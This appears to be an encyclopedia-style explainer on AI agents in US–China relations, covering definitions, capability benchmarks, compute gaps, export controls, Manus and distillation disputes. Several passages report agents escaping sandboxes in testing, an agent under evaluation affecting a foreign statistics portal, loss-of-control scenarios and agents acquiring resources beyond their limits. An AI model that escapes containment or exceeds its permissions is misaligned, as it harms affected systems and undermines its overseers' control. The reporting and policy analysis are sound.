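# AI agents in relations between the United States and China

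## What is an AI agent, and why does it matter between the United States and China?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an artificial intelligence (AI) model, that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits, an agent can go on to book a flight, fix faulty code or pay an invoice. Companies in the United States and China build most of the advanced agents. The two governments compete over the technology, and each fears harm from the other's. In September 2026 they agreed to hold official talks on AI.

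### How an agent works

The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) uses office work to illustrate the difference between an AI assistant and an AI agent. An assistant drafts an email for a person to read and send, whereas an agent managing a calendar accepts invitations and moves appointments while its owner is offline.

Suppose the calendar agent's owner wakes up with a fever and tells it to move the day's meetings to next week. That instruction is the goal. The agent's core is a large language model, trained on enormous amounts of text, which turns the goal into a plan, also written as text: look up today's meetings, find out when the other people are free, move each meeting, and tell everyone. The model can only produce output, so it cannot open the calendar itself. Instead, it makes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format that names a tool and the information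 to fetch. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new text, which engineers call the observation. Here, the observation might be a list of four meetings, one of them with a client at another company.

The model generates the next step from the goal, the plan and the observation. The agent has access to the colleagues' calendars, so it moves three meetings at once. It has no access to the client's calendar, so it uses the email tool to send a polite message proposing two new times. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished, the software reaches a limit on the number of steps, or the owner stops it. No programmer wrote a rule for clients with private calendars; the model generated that step from the situation. This ability makes agents useful, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything an agent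 will do.

Engineers call the software around the model its scaffolding. It holds the list of tools and runs the ones the model requests. A language model on its own retains nothing between requests, so the scaffolding saves notes, earlier results and the owner's preferences, and feeds the relevant ones back in. It also enforces limits on which accounts, files and payment systems the agent may use.

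An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, worked with the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Canadian and New Zealand bodies to write guidance on agents. In one scenario from the guidance, a company lets an agent approve purchases and, for convenience, gives it wide access to the finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses gains all of that access and can rewrite contracts and approve payments, while the logs show only a trusted agent doing its usual work. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Organisations seem to be less cautious in practice, since only 14.4% of those in a survey by the software company Gravitee, cited by the National Law Review, reported that their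 agents go live with full security approval. However, Gravitee sells tools for managing such systems, so it has some interest in a bleak figure.

One agent can also start others. A coordinating agent splits a large job into pieces, hands each to a sub-agent and combines the results. Teams get more work done, but errors can spread to more agents. If one agent accepts whatever another sends it, anyone who controls the second has some control over the first.

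Developers therefore often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them from affecting outside systems. A calendar agent in a sandbox would practise on a copy of the calendar, with no working email. Sandboxes do not always contain agents, and *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists incidents from that year, most of them during testing, involving agents built on American models and on China's Kimi K3.

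### What Beijing and Washington mean by the word

China's official definition of an AI agent comes from the Implementation Opinions, its policy document of 8 May 2026 on agents. According to *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, the document defines agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Three bodies issued it: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handles economic planning; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry. The technical committee TC260 writes the national cybersecurity standards that turn such policies into detailed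 requirements.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, defined AI agent systems in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a call for public comment published in January 2026. Under this definition, an agent system must have one or more generative AI models, plus "scaffolding software" that gives a model tools and some choice about how to use them. It may contain several sub-agents, and people can deploy it "with little to no human oversight". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued the request. CAISI used to be the AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop, and is industry's main contact in government for evaluating AI, according to Executive Gov. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls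 on advanced chips for China.

The Chinese definition lists capacities and the American one lists parts, but the calendar agent fits both. A factory robot with no generative model could fit the Chinese wording but not NIST's. A simple agent that keeps no memory between tasks fits NIST's wording but lacks one of the five Chinese capacities, if they are read strictly. NIST limits its inquiry to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and leaves out ordinary chatbots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, falls between the two, defining an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little or no oversight. Negotiators writing a rule about agents would have to reconcile these differences, but they would mostly be talking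 about the same systems.

### The American term "super intelligence"

The name for the broader technology is less settled. NIST's January notice uses the term "artificial intelligence". A notice from the same office today would probably use "Super Intelligence", or SI, because of the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September.

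Trump had floated the change a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, arguing that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order directs federal agencies to use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Its stated reason is that "artificial intelligence" no longer adequately describes what the systems can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, offers a second reason, a wish to improve the technology's image at a time when 71% of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails on it.

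The name has no legal effect. The order adopts an existing statute's definition of artificial intelligence as its definition of SI: machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This includes email spam filters. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order alters no statute and imposes no duty on private parties. The order did give the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact.

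Usage remains inconsistent. Giella found both terms on one State Department web page, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". When American officials speak of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, they mean talks about AI in general, including agents. The name does not imply that either country has built a machine smarter than people.

### Closed and open-weight models

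What a government can do about a troublesome agent depends heavily on how the developer released the underlying model. A model's abilities lie in its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

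Suppose a company in Shenzhen builds an agent on a closed American model, and the agent starts probing hospital networks in Ohio. The agent sends a request to the American provider's servers for each step it takes. The provider can inspect these requests and suspend the account, which stops the agent because it can't generate its next step without the model. The provider has to notice the problem first, and customers can disguise their location or buy access through a reseller, but a company subject to American law is still able to stop the agent.

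If a group in Ohio instead builds its agent on a Chinese open-weight model, the weights are on the group's own computers, and neither the Chinese developer nor Beijing can withdraw them. The group can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An expert report summarised in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* similarly concludes that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace when the weights are open.

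Some control over an open-weight agent remains, but it shifts from the developer to whoever hosts the agent or receives its traffic, often in another country. The agent needs compute, meaning processing power, and the owner of the machines can refuse to run it. It also needs websites and accounts to act on, and their operators can block it.

A provider's ability to switch off a closed model reassures American regulators, but it also gives Beijing a reason to build on something else. A hospital or factory whose agents run on a foreign provider's model can lose them overnight in a political dispute. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a newsletter commentary with an English translation of the Implementation Opinions, notes their emphasis on open-source frameworks, open-source chips and domestic operating systems. It interprets this emphasis as a refusal to let the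 next generation of AI infrastructure depend entirely on foreign technology.

### Why agents become a matter between governments

Agents can cause diplomatic trouble that much other software does not, partly because of their speed. An agent can complete its cycle in seconds and run all night, and a team of agents can do so in parallel. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how a failure can start without an attacker. A small flaw in coordination makes agents re-plan and pass vague subtasks back and forth. The extra traffic strains the system, some agents begin producing false results, and others build on those results. There may be hundreds of actions to untangle by the time a person has read the first alert, and a foreign ministry can need that long just to find out whom to call.

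Agents also routinely reach systems abroad. If the feverish owner's client works in Shanghai, the calendar agent has already acted across the border, harmlessly. The result was worse in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent under evaluation affected an Australian statistics portal, an event that became public only in September. A government whose systems are affected this way has to decide whether it is facing an accident or an attack, and the two can look very much alike. Server logs record what a program did and where the connection came from, but not why it acted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, adds that with several agents involved it may be hard even to establish when and how a failure occurred. Identifying the model helps little, since a Chinese open-weight model may be running in Texas or in a third country.

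People fill such gaps with what they already believe about the other side. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that around 2020 serious defence officials in both Washington and Beijing were close to convinced that the other was putting AI in or near its nuclear launch controls, although the systems of the day were clearly too brittle for it. The two presidents later pledged to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Edelman takes this as evidence that patient talks can dispel such suspicions, but it is only one case, and both sides had strong reasons to agree. In the same collection, Patricia Kim worries more about terrorists and rogue states, because AI is far easier to obtain than enriched uranium and harder to monitor. If such a group used an agent, Washington and Beijing could each suspect the other.

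Loss of control is the accident that experts discuss most, but they use the phrase for very different things. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date". It also describes a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that runs from deviations, which do harm short of national consequences, through severe damage that people can contain with difficulty, to events that are permanent and as severe as possible. For relations between governments, a broad definition is the most useful, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. This would include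 an agent that was out of control in a foreign network for one afternoon, which is long enough to cause a diplomatic incident.

Experts everywhere disagree about how likely the worst cases are, and Geopolitechs describes a national pattern in the dispute. It says many American experts worry that agents could get past limits on their resources and acquire more by themselves. Many Chinese experts, it says, answer that such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can impose compute quotas, credit ceilings and access rules, or shut the system down. This is one commentator's generalisation, not a survey, and the Implementation Opinions also list loss of operational control among the risks. The Chinese argument is strong when an agent's operator sets such limits and checks that they hold, but weaker when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers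 and has no intention of setting any.

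## How far have agents spread in each country?

By late 2026 the best agents can finish well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. But in a test built from real freelance jobs, the best agent produced acceptable work less than one time in six. Both were measured carefully, and the results differ because the tests do. Comparisons between the United States and China also depend on what each measure tests.

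### What agents can do

The best-known measure of agents' abilities comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers work out how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the tasks to agents. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is the latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that the figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

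The horizon is the amount of human labour an agent can replace at a 50% success rate, not the time it can work alone, as METR (2026) explained in January. Agents usually work much faster than people, so one with a one-week horizon might spend an hour on a forty-hour task and fail half the time. The estimates are rough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. The uncertainty grows as models pass nearly everything in a test, because only the few hardest tasks still tell them apart. The November update therefore added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them.

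Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests of this kind favour tidy work, because a computer has to be able to mark the answer right or wrong. Naam prefers figures from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October, the estimated share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By these figures, agents succeed half the time on tasks of about two or three hours, far short of a week. Success also varied by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

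The Remote Labor Index is even closer to real work, since it consists of freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model from mid-2026, reached 15.8%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on office tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them top Epoch's index of general ability.

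These results are compatible. Agents have improved very quickly on every measure, and they do best when someone can state the goal precisely and check the result. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save a programmer a lot of time if failures are easy to spot, but it would be a poor choice for paying hospital bills.

### Closed agents in the United States

American companies mostly sell agents that run on closed models, mainly for coding and office work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and install and test software. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer as a person would, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

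The heaviest documented use of agents is at the companies that build the models. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, so the figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic's figure for AI research and development, a broader activity than coding, is much lower. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so it is not independent.

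Four outside researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, is moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Few people can check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

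METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that provides firmer evidence, but only for one task. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two generations of agent, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working unaided.

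In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent services a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Few other employers could afford that, so companies like OpenAI may show what heavy use looks like, but they are a bad guide to how far agents have spread through the American economy.

### Phones, office apps and OpenClaw in China

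In China, agents have reached the public largely through phones and popular apps. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of a phone, made with the manufacturer ZTE, on which its Doubao assistant could operate other companies' apps to compare prices or place an order. Several of the largest apps, including the messaging service WeChat, soon restricted it. Alibaba had an easier time because it owns the services its agent needs, and in January 2026 it connected its Qwen assistant to its own shopping, payment and travel apps. Office agents have also spread through existing products. Alibaba's DingTalk and ByteDance's Feishu, which already held many companies' messages, calendars and documents, now offer agents that work on them.

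OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, provides scaffolding without a model. Users install it on a computer, connect it to a model of their choice and send it instructions through a messaging app. It became a craze in China in early 2026. People called running it "raising a lobster", after the project's logo, and queued outside the headquarters of the internet company Tencent in Shenzhen to have engineers install it for them. The software is free and works with Chinese open-weight models, so users don't need an American account. This also means nobody has a complete count of users, and an agent installed in March may not still have been running in November.

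In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published "AI Plus", a plan to bring AI into areas including industry, research, consumer products, public services and government. The targets are over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The official figure for 2025 is 40%.

These percentages combine agents with other applications and "new-generation intelligent terminals" (devices such as AI phones, computers, cars and wearables). The government has not published how it calculates them, so it is unclear whether they are shares of people, companies or devices, or whether anyone has to use a device's AI features for it to count. In a town of 1,000 adults where 700 own a device with AI features and 100 give tasks to an agent, adoption would be 70% if devices count and 10% if only agents do. China could therefore meet its 2027 target largely through people replacing old phones as they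 normally would. The percentages are good evidence of what Beijing wants and of the pressure on local officials and companies to show progress, but they can't be used to compare China with the United States.

### The gap in models

Most measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models compare closed models with open-weight ones. This works as a stand-in because the strongest closed models on the market are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

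*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows daily and drops suddenly when a better open-weight model is released, so a difference of a few weeks between two estimates may mean nothing.

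In Raschka's figures, China also leads in open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, about three months further behind than Kimi.

Other tests show longer lags. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the gap on a general index averages four months from January to May 2026. In October Epoch found a gap of six to seven months in cyber ability, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Government tests of the previous version, GLM-5.2, don't suggest that Chinese models are especially weak at hacking. The American testing centre CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025 and in cyber ability to one from February 2026, which puts it about six months behind overall but only four on cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models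 on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model four to seven months behind on cyber, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The three organisations used different tasks, and "cyber ability" covers many skills.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data by accident. If this helps open-weight developers more than closed ones, public scores understate the gap.

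The last difference is that researchers usually test an open-weight model at full size on a large server, while many of the people who download one have much less hardware. A report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's task lengths. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that this holds only for the full models. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A Chinese factory that runs agents on its own modest machines to keep its data in-house therefore faces a much larger gap than 4.4 months.

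These estimates cover only released models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and outsiders cannot tell whether the gap between the two countries' unreleased models is wider or narrower.

### The gap in compute

The difference in compute is far larger. In November, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips from the American company Nvidia, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million. Epoch had no access to the buildings. It used satellite images of the cooling equipment to judge when each building began operating, and combined this with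 company disclosures and the known properties of Huawei's chips. Horinger is growing fast, from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to a projected 141,000 in early 2028, but that would still be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

Comparing the two sites exaggerates the national difference, since a country can spread its chips over many buildings. Epoch estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, compared with fourteen to one for the two sites. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled in through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all China's compute, but the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

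The gap in new chips is wider still, partly because of American export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Memory is the bottleneck because a processor can only work as fast as data reaches it. Epoch projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte, a combined difference of about a hundredfold.

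China can trail by only a few months with a seventh of the compute because the lag describes only the best model its companies have released, and one well-run laboratory with enough chips can build that model. Total compute determines how many laboratories can try, how many experiments each can run, and how many agents can work for customers at the same time. Chinese developers have also become good at using less compute, for instance with designs that activate only the parts of a model that a request needs.

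### Does America lead in ability and China in deployment?

People often say that the United States builds better AI models and China puts them to better use. The United States does lead in models, by a matter of months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead rates models from China and the "G7+", a group of advanced economies that includes the United States, as at parity.

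China may well lead in the number of people who own a device with an assistant on it, but that doesn't mean it leads in the amount of work agents do. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in connected devices, which fits the AI Plus target's emphasis on phones and other hardware. But they rate the G7+ as dominant in digital applications and services, the category closest to office and coding agents.

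Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, seems to support the claim. In May 2026 its customers used the top American and top Chinese laboratories' models about equally. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, which would put use of the Chinese models at 1.8 times that of the American ones. By August, Chinese companies had built seven of the ten most used models. But these figures are weak evidence of deployment in China. OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to try different models, and the figures count a programmer in Berlin or Texas the same as one in Hangzhou. They also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The traffic does show that Chinese models have spread,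 including to places where American companies would like to sell.

China is behind on revenue, however. Its six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. That gap is hard to interpret because prices differ so much. In July, an average job in one set of tests cost $2.75 on Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 on Kimi K3 and $0.04 on DeepSeek's best model. A company with a tenth of the revenue of one charging Fable's price would do about seven times as many jobs if it charged DeepSeek's price, but fewer than a third as many if it charged Kimi's.

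No published figure counts the work that agents do in each country, but compute limits how much they can do. A long task can take an agent hundreds of calls to its model, so a country needs a great many chips to run large numbers of capable agents. China has far fewer chips than the United States, and must use some of them to train new models. Its companies can stretch the supply with smaller models that need less compute and are good enough for ordering dinner and for much office work. China will find it hardest to deploy agents widely for long tasks, which need the most compute and are where the newest American agents excel.

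## How does rivalry shape the way agents are built and released?

American policy is partly responsible for China's shortage of chips. The American government also limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad, and has told its civilian agencies to stop using a Chinese model. The Chinese government has reversed the sale of an agent company to an American buyer, and American laboratories turn Chinese customers away. These measures affect which agents get built, where they run and who can use them. The claim that rivalry also leads both countries to release agents before they are safe is harder to establish because it rests mostly on theory.

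### Chips and rented computing power

The United States has used export controls, which are limits on selling goods or technology abroad, to keep advanced AI chips from China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best chips. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Washington charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

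Beijing was a bigger obstacle than Washington to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, they held off after guidance from their own government. Beijing wants them to use domestic chips, and reportedly worries about hidden vulnerabilities in hardware that has been through the United States. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

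An H200 has about the same rated processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong were enough for more than seven sites the size of Horinger. They could have run a great many agents. Beijing apparently preferred to leave them there and keep pressing Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. A company in Hangzhou could run agents for customers in Jakarta from a Malaysian data centre, without any chip entering China. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already in place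 if the data centre starts renting them out in this way. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere.

The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 chips, so the limit allows roughly five to twelve such installations, each able to serve many users at once. A Chinese company could therefore run a modest agent business abroad without a licence, but it could not rent enough chips to train a leading model.

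The rule probably also hurts training more than agents. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single site or to linked sites that share resources or balance workloads. Training a large model needs thousands of chips working together. Agents working for different customers don't need to be on the same site, so a company might be able to spread them over unconnected data centres and stay under the limit at each. It couldn't then shift work between sites when one is busy, and Commerce could tighten the definition.

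China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier after reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University also blamed domestic pressure and struggles between departments. If Doshi and Chen are right, at least some of what looks like American strategy towards China is a response to domestic politics.

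A day before the rule came out, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration. It is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (VOA, 2026). They promise to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, and to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks. The declaration affects agents only indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese developers to get chips through these countries. Membership doesn't earn a country much trust, since Commerce put Singapore on its list of risky destinations the day after the announcement. Beijing's spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to closed groupings in AI.

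### Agent companies and models

Manus is an agent that carries out tasks such as market research, coding and data analysis. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025, moved the business to Singapore that summer and laid off staff in China. Meta bought Manus in December for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January 2026 and barred two of the founders from leaving the country in March. In late April the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, ordered the two companies to undo the deal.

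A person briefed on China's decision to block Meta's purchase of Manus told the Financial Times that undoing a completed purchase is hard, and that Beijing mainly wanted to deter similar deals and gain leverage before a summit with Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But Meta did give up Manus. In August, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete data some of them had generated since the purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

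Other founders had hoped that they too could avoid interference from both governments by moving to Singapore, a strategy that *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) calls "Singapore-washing." Congress has blocked American investors from backing Chinese AI companies directly, and Beijing now seems willing to interfere with companies that have already left. A Chinese founder with a good agent therefore has to decide early which country's money and customers to give up.

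American laboratories also restrict who can use their models. Anthropic's terms of service bar Chinese companies from using Claude. In the spring of 2026, the company refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, a model that can find software weaknesses at scale, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. The refusal withholds a defensive tool as well as a weapon, because defenders could use such a model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It also prevents Chinese researchers from independently checking what American companies report about the model's dangers. Chinese companies can respond by building substitutes, and 360 Security Technology is among those that claim to have done so.

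### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that wants its agent to be better at repairing software can give the stronger model thousands of broken programs and record each command it issues, the result, and what it tries next. The developer then trains its own model to produce similar sequences. This does not require access to the stronger model's weights, so closed models can be distilled too.

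In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of sending Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, of copying Claude Fable 5. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Chinese embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", as quoted in Shepard (2026), *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, China also called them unfounded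 and said the whole industry uses distillation.

China is right that distillation is common. American laboratories distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and nobody objects. But the American complaint is about fake accounts and evading limits on access, which the Chinese replies do not address. Even this may not be theft. Some legal specialists cited in Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* think a model's output probably doesn't count as intellectual property, which would leave American companies suing over broken terms of service. How much Chinese developers gained is also unclear. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, and others say distillation may have helped them earlier but is not the main reason for their recent progress. OpenAI has itself complained about distillation, so it has little reason to play the problem down.

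The dispute already affects how American companies run their services. The three agencies advised them to alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation, and to share what they learn about it. Legitimate customers who use agents could get worse answers as a result, because agents send long runs of automated requests at all hours, which can look like someone harvesting outputs.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

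Moonshot spent a great deal of money on Kimi K3 and then let anyone download it. One reason is the chip shortage. A company that sells access to a closed model needs enough chips to serve all its customers, whereas people who download a model supply their own chips. The November rule strengthens this incentive. Its limit doesn't appear to cover a host in Singapore that runs Kimi for its own customers, since that host gives no computing power to a Chinese company, but it would cover a host that runs Kimi on Moonshot's behalf.

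Open weights also reassure foreign customers, who can keep their data at home and can't be cut off. Chinese policy on agents favours open source too, but Beijing may not always want the best Chinese models to be freely available. In mid-October it proposed restricting exports of certain advanced models, according to KSAT's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Washington's November rule, by contrast, removed a control on exporting model weights that the government had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

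Americans are debating whether to restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes two camps. One wants to keep the models out of American infrastructure because of the security risks, and also cites the alleged theft. The other, mostly engineers who rely on the models, warns about the downsides of restricting software and denies that any theft occurred. Huang has said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed an open letter against sweeping restrictions on techniques that matter for innovation.

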